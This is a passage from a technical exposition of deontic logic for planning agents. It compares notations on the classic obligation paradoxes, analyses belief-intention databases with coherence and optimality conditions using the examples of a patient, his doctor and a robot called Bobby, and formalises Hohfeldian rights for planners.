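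The inference is also valid on the best-situations reading of conditional obligation, because if the letter is mailed in all the best situations, then it is mailed or burned in all of them. It is valid in Meyer and colleagues' logic of actions too, but they consider it harmless if "or" is read in its logical sense. For a planner that checks the violation constant, it is indeed harmless, since burning the letter still counts as a breach of the duty to mail it. The other three notations, including Dong and colleagues', avoid the inference because they do not allow an obligation to do one thing or another. This is a limitation, because some real duties have that form, such as a guest's duty to bring dessert or salad. In the lightweight logic, a builder could define a new fact, "the guest has brought a dish", and make that obligatory.

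In Chisholm's example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which states what to do once another obligation has been or will be broken.

Standard deontic logic cannot represent all four sentences so that they are consistent and none follows from another. If the second sentence means that "if he goes, he tells them" ought to be true, then the first two together imply that he ought to tell them. The third and fourth imply that he ought not to, and the logic does not allow both obligations. Other ways of writing the conditionals avoid the contradiction but make one sentence follow from another.

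With Dong and colleagues' single violation constant, v, the result depends on the order of events. Suppose Jones can tell his neighbours at time 0 and go at time 1. The duty to go means that not going brings about v at time 2, whether or not he has told them. The third sentence could add only that telling and then not going brings about v at time 2, so it is redundant. If Jones had to go first and tell them afterwards, the violations would occur at different times and the problem would disappear. Meyer and colleagues solve it for the original order by giving each norm its own constant, so that telling and then not going breaks two norms, while not going without having told them breaks one.

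The conditional notation O(g|d) represents all four sentences correctly, as long as we don't use both kinds of detachment without restriction. Defeasible deontic logic and the lightweight logic use factual detachment, and imply that Jones ought to go and ought not to tell. Since telling comes before going, Jones needs to know at time 0 whether he will go. A planner can check this in the plan it is considering.

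**Forrester's gentle murder.** Doe ought not to kill his mother. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He kills her. In standard deontic logic, it follows that he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, so it also follows that he ought to kill her, which contradicts the first premise.

With one violation constant, a gentle killing and a brutal one both lead to v, so the second norm makes no difference. With two constants, a gentle killing breaks one norm and a brutal killing breaks both. The best-situations reading is also consistent, since the best situations contain no killing and the best situations with a killing contain a gentle one. Defeasible deontic logic passes if the builder writes two separate rules, because an obligation to kill gently does not produce an obligation to kill. But with the chain "do not kill ⊗ kill gently", a gentle murderer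 would count as compliant. The lightweight logic passes because it treats the two obligations as unrelated propositions.

Two duties can conflict directly. For example, someone may have promised Jones to meet him now and promised another friend, Smith, not to meet Jones now. Standard deontic logic does not allow both obligations to hold. Dropping the axiom that forbids such conflicts is not enough, because the remaining principles would then imply that any conflict makes everything obligatory.

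A single violation constant has the same two problems. Meeting Jones and not meeting him both bring a violation, which contradicts Dong and colleagues' axiom, and without the axiom every action becomes obligatory. Using a separate constant for each promise avoids both problems, as long as the builder assumes only that each violation is avoidable on its own. The best-situations reading fails because the best situations cannot include both meeting Jones and not meeting him. Defeasible deontic logic stays consistent but derives neither duty unless one promise is stronger. An agent using it would not find out that it was about to break a promise. The lightweight logic keeps both duties and leaves the choice between them to a separate step.

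| Notation | Ross | Chisholm | Forrester | Direct conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation constant, single actions | Passes | Fails in the original order | Fails | Fails |
| A violation constant for each norm | Fails, harmlessly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Conditional obligation, best situations | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Passes | Passes | Passes with separate rules | Consistent, but unranked duties cancel out |
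| Lightweight Deontic Logic | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The lightweight logic does best partly because it derives few consequences. A builder who uses it has to write down many that a stronger logic would derive.

### Choosing a notation

Meyer and colleagues hold that someone specifying a particular system can use any logic adequate for it, without solving every philosophical problem about obligation. They think most of the paradoxes do no harm in such systems, but that those about contrary-to-duty obligations do. Any practical notation has to handle these obligations because real rules often specify what to do after a breach.

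Hatschka and colleagues suggest that the builder first sort the norms by type. Some hold without conditions, some have conditions or exceptions, and some, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after a breach. Some norms require several things together, and others require any one of several. The builder then works out which actions exclude each other and which norms take priority. Exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations need particular care because they can look alike in English. In one of their examples, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. As an exception, a cottage by the sea may have a fence, which can be any colour. Inland, a white fence is still a breach, though it is better than a fence of another colour.

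Defeasible deontic logic is the natural choice for statutes with many exceptions, because a new exception needs only a new rule and a ranking. The lightweight logic is better for an agent that must track every duty it will break. Neither logic has built-in moments and actions, which a planner needs and Dong and colleagues' notation provides. A builder can combine the two logics by using defeasible rules to work out which duties apply at each step of a candidate plan, and a separate violation constant for each norm to record any breach in the resulting state.

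## Keeping violations out of an agent's intentions

Marking the states that follow a violation affects an agent's behavior only if some part of its design uses the marks. Dong and colleagues use them when the agent decides whether to adopt an intention. They take an existing method for keeping an agent's intentions consistent with its beliefs and add a condition about violations.

### Beliefs and intentions in two databases

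The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed the underlying design in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). A planner works out what to do and sends its results to two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions of the form (a, t), meaning "do action a at time t". The design treats the planner as a black box, and the databases only have to keep their contents consistent, both separately and together. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (van Zee and Doder, 2016) reports that Shoham and two collaborators later developed these ideas into Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

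van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, use a household robot called Bobby to show why intentions need times. One version of Bobby drops its current task whenever someone gives it another. The next version puts off the shopping until just before the shop closes, is late because of an open bridge, and comes home with nothing. A third version can keep a schedule but can't rearrange it. It starts three hours of cleaning at noon, misses its two o'clock shopping trip and has nothing to cook for dinner.

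van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, list four conditions that Shoham places on the databases. The beliefs must be consistent, and the agent can intend at most one action for any moment. If it intends an action, it must believe that the action's effects will follow. It need not believe that the action's preconditions will hold, as long as it does not believe that they will fail. This last condition leaves room for partial plans. Avery can intend to apply for early retirement, for example, before he knows how he will get his test result.

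To make this precise, van Zee and colleagues developed a branching-time logic, from which Dong and colleagues take the symbols □ₜ, ◇ₜ and do(a)ₜ. A model is a tree of states linked by actions, together with one path through the tree that represents what actually happens. As in classical planning, each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. If an action's precondition holds, the agent does the action on some path. The converse is not an axiom, so the tree can also contain paths on which the agent does an action whose listed precondition is false. Van Zee and colleagues left it out so that a planner can form intentions before it knows whether their preconditions hold.

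The logic distinguishes strong beliefs, which hold whichever plan the agent carries out, from weak beliefs, which follow from the strong ones if we assume that the agent does what it intends. Formally, strong beliefs are statements that begin with □₀, and combinations of these, so they describe the whole tree. Weak beliefs can also describe the path that the agent has chosen.

Avery starts with no intentions and one strong belief, the norm from the previous section, which Dong and colleagues call RK: if he has the test at time 0 and asks at time 1, a violation occurs at time 3 unless the doctor informs him at time 2. Suppose the intentions (test, 0) and (ask, 1) now go into the database. His strong beliefs stay the same, but he weakly believes that the test and the request will happen, and therefore that the doctor will have a duty to inform him. When both have happened, he believes this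 strongly. (In legal terms, his request exercises a power to create the duty.)

Without this separation, an agent can abandon a plan because it expects the plan to succeed. In a well-known example, a robot intends to save a girl called Nell from an oncoming train. It concludes that Nell will be safe, sees no further reason to save her and drops the intention. If the belief that Nell will be safe is only a weak belief, the database shows that this belief depends on the rescue.

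### When intentions cohere with beliefs

The coherence condition is that the agent's beliefs leave it possible to carry out all its intended actions. van Zee and Doder consider an agent that would like to attend a workshop at time 0 and a conference at time 1 but can afford only one of them. An earlier test, by Thomas Icard and colleagues, wrongly accepts both trips because it requires only a path on which each intended action's precondition holds at the right time. On the path where the agent stays at home at time 0, it has the money for the workshop at time 0 and still has the money for the conference at time 1, so both preconditions hold.

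The solution is to give preconditions to whole sequences of actions. The proposition pre(workshop, conference)₀ is true only if the agent can attend the workshop and then still attend the conference. If there is a gap between two intended actions, some other action has to fill it. For the intentions (a, 1) and (b, 3), the formula is

Cohere(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(a, x, b)₁,

where ⋁ₓ means "for at least one action x". The beliefs and intentions are coherent if the strong beliefs do not imply that this formula is false.

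A program can always determine whether they are coherent, because only finitely many different trees are possible up to a given time. But the formula grows quickly. With six available actions, there are 7,776 ways to fill a gap of five moments.

### Adding an intention

When the planner sends a new intention, the database may have to drop some old ones. Van Zee and colleagues give five postulates for this. In the examples below, Bobby can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both.

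| Postulate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The resulting intentions are coherent with the beliefs | Bobby can't end up intending to buy both food and equipment |
| P2 | If the new intention is coherent by itself, the agent adopts it | Bobby intends to buy food and is told to buy equipment, so it adopts the new intention at the expense of the old one |
| P3 | If the new intention is coherent with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all | Avery intends to have the test and then adds the intention to ask |
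| P4 | The result contains only old intentions and the new one | When Avery adds the intention to ask, the database does not also add a complaint |
| P5 | The agent drops no intention unnecessarily | If Bobby had money for both purchases, it would keep the intention to buy food |

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, and the planner sends the intention to buy equipment at time 1. By P2, Bobby adopts it. Bobby must then drop the intention to cook, because only one action is possible at time 1, and the intention to buy food, because Bobby can't afford both food and equipment, which leaves only the intention to buy equipment.

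Adopting an intention never changes the strong beliefs, which rules out wishful thinking. But learning something new can change the intentions. The database first revises its beliefs according to the AGM (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson) postulates, the standard rules for belief revision. It then drops intentions until the rest are coherent with the new beliefs.

This order can make an agent drop an intention unnecessarily when a new belief and a new intention arrive together. In one of van Zee and colleagues' examples, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and at the same time decides to go to the cinema instead of eating. If it considers both changes together, it keeps the dentist and adds the cinema. If it considers the belief first, it may drop the dentist to keep the meal, and then drop the meal for the cinema. Van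 Zee and colleagues therefore let the agent revise by a belief and an intention at once. Dong and colleagues simplify this by having the agent revise by only one at a time, so the problem can arise in their version.

The postulates also don't determine which old intention the agent should drop when it has a choice. Van Zee and colleagues construct a procedure that goes through the old intentions in chronological order and keeps each one that still fits. This is easy to compute, but it could drop an important appointment next week to keep a trivial errand tomorrow.

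### From coherence to optimality

Coherence concerns only what is possible, so an agent with coherent intentions may be committed to a crime. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and adds the intention to buy equipment at time 2, but can afford both only if it robs a bank at time 1. Because the robbery is possible, the intentions are coherent, and Bobby now weakly believes that it will rob a bank.

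van Zee and colleagues suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank, or removing robbery from its available actions. Both remedies make a forbidden action impossible in the model, which has the same drawback as writing the warehouse rule as a precondition. van Zee and colleagues also say that with this belief Bobby would reject the new intention. By P2, though, it would adopt the new intention and drop the food, because it can afford the equipment by itself.

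Dong and colleagues' alternative is the optimality condition, the stricter test that the agent can carry out its intended actions without a violation. Let s be the time of the first intended action and e the time of the last. Their formula is

Opt(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ [pre(aₛ, …, aₑ)ₛ ∧ ⋀ᵢ (do(aᵢ)ᵢ → ¬vᵢ₊₁)].

The symbol ⋁ again means that at least one way of filling the gaps must work, and ⋀ᵢ means that the last part must hold at every moment i from s to e. The condition therefore covers the actions that fill the gaps as well as the intended ones. A set of intentions is optimal if the strong beliefs do not imply that Opt(I) is false.

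Dong and colleagues obtain the new revision rule by replacing "coherent" with "optimal" in all five postulates. For example, P1 then requires the resulting intentions to be optimal, and P2 requires the agent to adopt any new intention that is optimal by itself. If Bobby believes that robbing a bank brings a violation, this rule should make it drop the food and buy the equipment without a robbery. The rule should also leave out any new intention that is unlawful by itself.

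### Testing the condition on Avery's doctor

Suppose the doctor has done the test and Avery has asked for the result. Dong and colleagues record each event as a strong belief that it necessarily happens, so the strong beliefs now include RK, □₀do(test)₀ and □₀do(ask)₁. Together they imply

□₀(¬do(inform)₂ → v₃).

Only one action can happen at time 2, so if she ignores Avery then, a violation follows at time 3. She can either inform him or ignore him, so both intentions are coherent. According to Dong and colleagues, only the intention to inform him is also optimal.

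But the formula they print doesn't have this result. For the intention to ignore Avery, it becomes

◇₀[pre(ignore)₂ ∧ (do(ignore)₂ → ¬v₃)].

This is true if the part in square brackets is true on at least one path. That part is true on the path where the doctor informs Avery. She could have ignored him, so pre(ignore)₂ is true. She does not ignore him, so "if she ignores him, no violation follows" is also true, because its first part is false. The intention to ignore Avery is therefore optimal under the printed formula merely because the doctor could inform him instead.

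The same problem affects every set of intentions. Given Dong and colleagues' axiom that a violation is always avoidable, the printed condition is equivalent to coherence. Suppose a set of intentions is coherent. Then the precondition for the whole sequence is true at time s on some path. The precondition depends only on the state at time s, so it is true on every path through that state. By applying the axiom repeatedly, we can choose actions from that state that lead only to states without violations until just after time e. On the path with these actions, every ¬vᵢ₊₁ is true, so each "if … then" statement in the formula is true whatever the agent does on that path. The intentions are therefore optimal. Conversely, any optimal set is coherent because the formula includes the precondition for the sequence.

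Icard and colleagues' test for coherence had a similar flaw, since it could rely on a path where the agent doesn't do what it intends. The remedy here is to replace "if the agent does the action, no violation follows" with "the agent does the action and no violation follows":

Opt*(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ [pre(aₛ, …, aₑ)ₛ ∧ ⋀ᵢ (do(aᵢ)ᵢ ∧ ¬vᵢ₊₁)].

This is probably what Dong and colleagues meant, since they explain that the condition "requires the execution of some action" to fill a gap. For the intention to ignore Avery, the corrected formula requires a path on which the doctor ignores him at time 2 and no violation occurs at time 3. The strong beliefs rule out such a path, though they allow one on which she informs him and no violation occurs.

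| Intention for time 2 | Coherent | Optimal as printed | Optimal as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform Avery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore Avery | Yes | Yes | No |

These results assume that Avery has already asked. Dong and colleagues make the comparison before he asks, and state that ignoring him at time 2 necessarily brings a violation. This does not follow, because the doctor has no duty if Avery never asks. The claim also contradicts their next example, where they say the same beliefs do not yet imply a prohibition on ignoring him. To exclude the intention to ignore Avery even before he asks, the builder can add a strong belief that the doctor can ignore him at time 2 only if he asked at time 1.

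The builder should also correct one of the definitions. Dong and colleagues equate the precondition for informing Avery with the doctor's knowledge of the result, and also with the effect of Avery's request. Taken literally, this makes "the doctor knows the result" and "Avery has asked" the same proposition. They should be separate propositions, and both must be true before the doctor can inform him.

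### What the condition does not guarantee

The "optimality" condition tests only whether a plan is lawful and, despite its name, doesn't identify the best plan. Any lawful plan passes, even if another is much better. Choosing between unlawful plans requires some way of measuring degrees of violation, because the condition rejects minor and serious breaches alike.

Passing the test does not guarantee compliance either, even with the corrected formula. The agent's beliefs only have to be consistent with a violation-free path, so the less an agent knows about the rules and facts, the more of its intentions pass. For example, an agent in the copyright benchmark that hasn't read a picture's copyright notice can't rule out that the picture is free to use, so its intention to publish it would pass.

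The condition also covers violations only until just after the last intended action. In the earlier example where a program does the doctor's job, it runs the test at time 0 and deletes the result at time 1. If Avery asks at time 2, the program has to inform him at time 3, and the violation occurs at time 4. But if the database contains only the intentions to test and delete, the condition covers violations only up to time 2, so it allows the deletion.

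Extending the test to time 4 would not be enough, because of the axiom that a violation is always avoidable. Suppose the program believes that it can't inform Avery of his result after deleting it, and that it will have a duty to inform him if he asks. A request after the deletion would then make a violation unavoidable. Since the axiom rules this out, the program would infer that Avery cannot ask after the deletion.

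A stricter condition would require the agent's beliefs to rule out violations on every path where it does what it intends. An agent would then have to check the copyright notice before it could intend to publish the picture. But if this condition also covered the doctor's reply, Avery could no longer intend to ask for his result, because on some paths the doctor ignores him. The test cannot distinguish the doctor's violations from Avery's when a single constant marks both.

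A compromise is to take account of how likely each outcome is. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024) do this in *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* when judging whether intentions are coherent. In their example, Theo has $5 and wants to attend a concert and buy a drink, which cost $5 each. The venue occasionally sends out free tickets, but he believes his chance of getting one is at most 1%. His two intentions are coherent in the ordinary sense, because he might get a free ticket. They are not coherent if the builder requires a way of acting that has more than a 5% chance of achieving both. Motamed and colleagues don't consider norms, but a builder could set a similar threshold for avoiding violations. An agent that didn't know whether a picture was copyrighted would then need evidence that it probably wasn't.

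### When the doctor ignores the request

People sometimes intend to break a rule, and a database that accepts only optimal intentions cannot represent this. Dong and colleagues therefore return to plain coherence for the case where the doctor decides to ignore Avery. Starting from the beliefs after his request, the intentions change in three steps:

1. The doctor intends to ignore Avery at time 2. This is coherent, so the database adds (ignore, 2).
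2. Avery intends to complain to the hospital director at time 3. He can complain if the doctor ignores him, so the database adds (complain, 3) and keeps (ignore, 2).
3. The doctor finds out that Avery intends to complain, and decides to inform him at time 2. By P2, the new intention takes priority. The database drops (ignore, 2), because it can hold only one intention for time 2. It also drops (complain, 3), because Avery can't complain if the doctor hasn't ignored him. Only (inform, 2) remains.

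The third step needs two corrections. First, the beliefs state that Avery can complain after the doctor ignores him, but they don't rule out a complaint otherwise. It is therefore coherent for the doctor to inform Avery and for Avery then to complain, so P5 requires the database to keep (complain, 3). The builder has to add the strong belief that if the doctor informs Avery at time 2, the precondition for complaining is false at time 3.

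Second, even this belief has no effect under Dong and colleagues' definition of a sequence's precondition:

pre(a, b)ₜ = pre(a)ₜ ∧ ◇ₜ(do(a)ₜ → pre(b)ₜ₊₁).

Here, too, an "if … then" statement appears inside a possibility operator. If a is informing and b is complaining, the last part is true because the doctor could ignore Avery instead. The builder should replace the arrow with "and", so that b must be possible after the agent does a. The original logic of van Zee and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires a path on which the agent does a and can then do b.

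Even with both corrections, the example does not explain why the doctor changes her mind. If Avery had never intended to complain, adding (inform, 2) would still have replaced (ignore, 2), simply because it was newer. To represent the complaint as a reason for informing him, the model would have to include the doctor's goals, such as avoiding trouble with the director.

In the example, the doctor only intends to ignore Avery. If she actually ignores him, the database should record this as □₀do(ignore)₂, like the test and the request. But then a violation occurs at time 3 on every path, which contradicts the axiom that a violation is always avoidable. The AGM postulates require the database to accept the new information and restore consistency, so it would have to drop its belief in the norm, the test or the request. Avery would then lose part of the grounds for his complaint.

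A builder can avoid this by starting a new tree at time 3, with the breach as part of the initial state. The axiom then applies only to violations that are still avoidable. With the new tree, the agent can also return to the optimality condition, which covers only violations that occur after the first intended action. Avery's complaint passes as long as it does not itself break a rule.

### One shared database

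Avery plans to apply or complain at time 3, depending on what the doctor does. The database can't store this plan because it allows only one intention for each moment and no conditional intentions. If it stores only the application, Avery must revise his intentions before he has a plan for being ignored. Dong and colleagues leave conditional plans for future work.

More expressive intentions would help. In Motamed and colleagues' logic for uncertain environments, an intention can be any formula about what happens along a path, such as "repeat this action until the goal is likely". Such a formula could combine Avery's two branches.

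Avery and the doctor also share one database of beliefs and one of intentions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that revising one agent's intentions can therefore change another's. The intention database doesn't record which agent has decided what. If Avery's planner sent (inform, 2), this would replace the doctor's intention to ignore him, so Avery would in effect be deciding for her.

*Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives separate intentions to each agent and each group, and lets agents act at the same time. In this model, intentions are weakly coherent if the agents could fulfil all of them by acting together in some way. They are strongly coherent if, in addition, each agent or group can fulfil its own intentions whatever the others do.

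In one example, Alice and Bob have to finish an article, which requires someone to write a proof, someone to write the introduction, and then both of them to discuss the article together. If Alice intends to write the proof, Bob intends to write the introduction, and they jointly intend to finish the article, their intentions are strongly coherent. If Bob also intends by himself to discuss the article afterwards, their intentions are only weakly coherent, because he can't force Alice to write the proof first. If both intend to write the introduction, their intentions are not even weakly coherent, because nobody writes the proof.

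When several ways to restore coherence are equally good, the method of Motamed and colleagues returns all of them. For instance, if two agents intend to do the same task and learn that exactly one of them must do it, the method does not choose which agent gives up the task.

Avery's intention to apply for early retirement is weakly coherent, because the doctor could inform him, but not strongly coherent, because she could ignore him. Weak coherence lets him rely on any cooperation that is possible, and strong coherence lets him rely on none. Motamed and colleagues suggest an intermediate condition, under which each group can achieve its goal if the others act on their own intentions. Avery expects an answer because the doctor will have a duty to give him one, and even the intermediate condition does not capture this reason.

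## Planning with rights

Avery expects an answer because he has a right to one. The methods described so far represent this right only as an obligation on the doctor that arises under certain conditions. But "right" can refer to several relations between two parties. An agent that relies on a right has to know which relation applies, because they call for different plans.

### Four kinds of right

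The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained in the early twentieth century that lawyers used the word "right" for different things without noticing. He separated four kinds of right and paired each with a position of the other party, its correlative. Xu Li and Réka Markovich apply his scheme to a patient's right to know a test result, in the conference proceedings edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023), *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. For Avery, the four rights are these:

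| Avery's right | The doctor's position | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | Duty | The doctor must inform him |
| Privilege | No-claim | He has no duty towards her to remain ignorant of the result |
| Power | Liability | By asking, he can give her a duty to inform him |
| Immunity | Disability | She cannot take away or alter his claim-right |

A right and its correlative are the same relation seen from two sides. When Avery gains a claim-right, the doctor gains a duty at the same moment. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2026) compares this to a board game in which moving one player's checker also moves the other's. A builder needs only duty and power as basic concepts, because a privilege is the absence of a duty to refrain and an immunity is the absence of the other party's power.

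Laws rarely specify which kind of right they create. Markovich and Roy, in *Formalizing the Right to Know*, give an example from Hungary, where citizens have a right to know what their politicians own. Members of parliament have to publish their asset declarations whether or not anyone asks, but local representatives have to publish theirs only if a citizen requests it. Citizens therefore have a claim-right against members of parliament and a power against local representatives. The rules are in separate statutes, a 2012 act for members of parliament and a 2011 act for local representatives, according to the Hungarian data protection authority (NAIH, 2020).

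Suppose a journalist uses a software agent to collect both kinds of declaration. For a member of parliament, the agent only has to look up the declaration, and if it is missing, someone has broken a duty. For a local representative, the plan also needs a step to request the declaration, because a missing one is not a breach until somebody has asked for it. An agent that mistook this power for a claim-right would wait for a publication that nobody yet had a duty to make.

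Other powers let their holder end a duty. Markovich and Roy point out that patients usually also have a right not to know, which lets a patient release the doctor from her duty to inform him.

### Power, permission and ability

Powers often come with permissions, but someone can have one without the other. In the same proceedings, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich use the example of former priests, who under canon law keep their sacramental powers but may no longer exercise them. Conversely, people may smoke in some places, but they don't exercise any power by doing so.

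Li and Markovich show why the difference matters when designing a database. Suppose a user is permitted to know whether p is true but forbidden to know whether q is true, and already knows that p and q are either both true or both false. If she asks about p, the database can withhold the answer. But if she also has the power to know whether p is true, like the right of access to one's own personal data in European law, then her question creates a duty to answer, and either answer reveals whether q is true. The designer can find this conflict before anyone asks only if the database's rules distinguish the power from a permission.

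Having a right also differs from being physically able to exercise it. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) describe someone who has a legal right to move freely in a building but cannot get past its barriers. The right is useless to that person even if nobody has broken a rule.

### Two separate literatures

Logicians including Stig Kanger, Lars Lindahl, David Makinson and Marek Sergot have studied Hohfeld's relations since the 1960s. Their theory of normative positions aims to map every legal relation that could logically hold between two parties. Dong and colleagues argue that the theory is of limited use for planning because it relies on a very weak logic of action called ET.

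In this logic, E(d)K means that the doctor, d, sees to it that K is true, where K is "Avery knows whether he is ill". The logic has only two principles for E. First, if the doctor sees to it that K is true, then K is true. Second, one can replace K in E(d)K with any logically equivalent statement. These principles are so weak that they don't imply that a doctor who sees to it that Avery knows both his result and his dosage also sees to it that Avery knows his result.

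The weakness has a purpose, since it lets logicians analyse rights without first deciding what an action is. But the logic doesn't specify which action would make K true, what must hold before the doctor can do it, or when its effect begins, and a planner needs all of this information.

Conversely, the logics of belief, desire and intention used in research on practical reasoning usually leave norms out altogether. The BOID architecture, named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, added obligations but not rights.

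Boer and Sileno suggest fitting rights into an agent's reasoning by matching a duty with a commitment, a claim with an expectation, a power with an available action, and a liability with a disposition to react to events. On this view, Avery's power to demand his result belongs among the actions he can choose, and his claim to an answer belongs among the things he expects. Dong and colleagues' databases of beliefs and intentions can hold both.

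### How a request creates a duty

Dong and colleagues' formula for Avery's right, RK, makes the doctor's duty conditional on the test and Avery's request. What Avery can derive from RK depends on his intentions and on what has already happened.

| Stage | What Avery can derive | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| He has no intentions yet | If he has the test and asks, the doctor must inform him | Strong |
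| He intends to have the test and ask | The doctor must inform him | Weak |
| The doctor has done the test | If he asks, she must inform him | Strong |
| He has asked | She must inform him | Strong |

At the second stage, the database forms his weak beliefs by adding do(test)₀ and do(ask)₁ to RK. Together they imply O(inform)₂. If he drops the intention to ask, his weak beliefs no longer include do(ask)₁ or the duty to inform. Once he has asked, the duty follows from the strong belief □₀do(ask)₁, so changing his intentions no longer affects it.

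A power is useful in planning because exercising it is an action with a predictable effect. Avery can treat asking as an action whose effect is a duty, just as a robot treats moving as an action whose effect is a new location. Working backwards from his application, he needs to know whether he is ill, and for that he needs the doctor to inform him. He can't perform the doctor's action, but he can ask, which makes it obligatory.

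A duty is still weaker than an ordinary effect. Let k₃ mean that Avery knows at time 3 whether he is ill, and v₃ that a violation has occurred at time 3. His weak beliefs imply k₃ if the doctor informs him at time 2, and v₃ if she does not. He can therefore conclude k₃ ∨ v₃. To conclude k₃, he must also assume ¬v₃, that the doctor will do her duty. Without the right, even this assumption would not help him, because the doctor could keep silent without any violation.

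RK does not allow for Avery changing his mind. If he asks and then exercises his right not to know before the doctor replies, the duty remains. The builder would have to add "and he has not withdrawn the request" to the condition, and leave time between the request and the reply for Avery to withdraw it.

### Who owes what to whom

Dong and colleagues' obligation O(inform)₂ contains an action and a time, but has no separate place for who has the duty or to whom it is owed. They acknowledge that they could leave the relation between the agents unstated because there are only two. In this example, one can guess both parties from the action's full name, inform(D, P), which means that the doctor informs the patient.

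The guess that the recipient of an action holds the claim-right fails when the recipient is a third party. Suppose Avery has the doctor promise to send his result directly to the pension office. She owes this duty to Avery, so he, not the office, can release her from it or complain if she breaks it. An agent working for the pension office would be wrong to conclude that the office holds the claim-right.

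Dong and colleagues also misapply their own definition of a privilege, which is the right-holder's freedom to act. In one example, they derive that the doctor is permitted to inform Avery and conclude that Avery has the privilege of requesting the information. In another, they derive that the doctor is permitted to do the test and conclude that Avery has the privilege of expecting it. By their definition, the doctor's permission to inform Avery is her privilege, and its correlative is that he has no claim to her silence. This doesn't determine whether he may ask. For example, a hospital could forbid patients to phone for results while leaving doctors free to call them.

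Their definition of permission also conflates being free to act with being able to act. P(inform)ₜ requires a course of events in which the doctor informs Avery without a violation. If she has lost the result and cannot inform him, no such course exists, so P(inform)ₜ is false. In this logic an act is forbidden exactly when it is not permitted, so she is forbidden to inform him, although no rule prohibits it. By contrast, *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains that eFLINT, a language for specifying norms, keeps permission separate from both ability and power. In eFLINT, every duty also has a holder and a claimant, and every power has a performer and a recipient.

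Finally, RK does not mark asking as the exercise of a power. The formula contains both do(test)₀ and do(ask)₁, and only the accompanying text explains that the test is a practical precondition whereas the request creates the duty. Many events create duties without anyone exercising a power. If Avery fainted in the surgery, the doctor would have to help him, but fainting is not a legal act. Boer and Sileno stress that, for Hohfeld, a power lets its holder change legal relations deliberately. A planner that looked only for events followed by useful duties might rate pretending to faint as highly as asking as a way to get the doctor's attention.

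### Directed duties

Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, use obligations that name both parties. O(a→b) means that a has a duty towards b. Their notation also has E for seeing to it that something is the case, K for knowledge and ◇ for possibility, here without a time. Applied to Avery, p, and his doctor, d, with K again short for "Avery knows whether he is ill", it gives a formula for each kind of right:

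| Avery's right | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | O(d→p) E(d) K | The doctor owes it to Avery to see to it that he knows |
| Privilege | ¬O(p→d) ¬E(p) K | Avery does not owe it to the doctor to refrain from finding out |
| Power | ◇E(p) O(d→p) E(d) K | Avery can bring it about that the doctor owes him this |
| Immunity | ¬◇E(d) ¬O(d→p) E(d) K | The doctor cannot bring it about that she no longer owes him this |

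The word "whether" in K is important because, as Markovich and Roy show, it avoids Åqvist's paradox. Suppose Avery is ill and we write instead that the doctor ought to see to it that Avery knows that he is ill. Nobody can know something false, so "Avery knows that he is ill" implies "Avery is ill". In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory, so it ought to be the case that Avery is ill.

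The notation can also express rights against everyone. A landowner, for instance, has a claim-right against every other person that they stay off the land. Markovich and colleagues write such a right as a long conjunction of directed duties, one for each other person. The Hungarian rule for members of parliament has the same structure in reverse, since each member owes publication to every citizen. A single publication fulfils all these duties, which a planner might miss if it treated each as a separate task.

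Because E and O can be nested, formulas can express duties to create other duties. In Markovich and colleagues' analysis of privacy, the state has a duty to each person to impose a duty on companies, and each company then has a duty to that person to let them control who has access to certain information. Under a further formula for enforcement, if the company breaks its duty, the courts acquire a duty to the person to make it comply. In practice, this gives the person a power to start a legal action. Avery's complaint to the hospital director works in the same way.

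All this still uses the weak logic of action. The formula for Avery's power implies that he can create the duty, but it doesn't imply that he does so by asking, or that the doctor has to do the test before she can inform him. The notation distinguishes the parties, but it has no preconditions, effects or times.

A builder could combine the two by giving each pair of agents its own violation constant. For example, v(d→p) would become true when the doctor breaks a duty to Avery. The directed duty to do a at time t would then be

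O(d→p)(a)ₜ = □ₜ(¬do(a)ₜ → v(d→p)ₜ₊₁).

The derivations from weak and strong beliefs still work when this constant replaces v in RK. If the doctor ignores the request, the resulting state shows who has wronged whom, and the rule about complaints can depend on that. Avery's privilege against the doctor would use the constant for his duties to her, v(p→d), so her permission could no longer be mistaken for his privilege. To separate powers from other events that create duties, the builder also needs a list of the acts that count as exercising a power.

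### Powers and duties that nobody can carry out

Marino and colleagues keep such a list and connect it to a model of what the agents can physically do. This model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the resources and conditions that currently exist. An action is possible when the tokens it needs are there, and performing it removes some tokens and adds others. The system stores each agent's current powers and duties alongside the net, and rules specify which of these begin or end when someone acts.

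In their example, an owner leaves goods with a broker, who may sell them for her. The owner has the power to instruct the broker to sell, and when she uses it the broker acquires a duty to do so. If the broker becomes insolvent, his power to sell ends and a creditor can seize the goods. Marino and colleagues looked for states in which the legal positions and the physical possibilities no longer match:

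- If the broker sells the goods, his power to sell remains in force with nothing left to sell.
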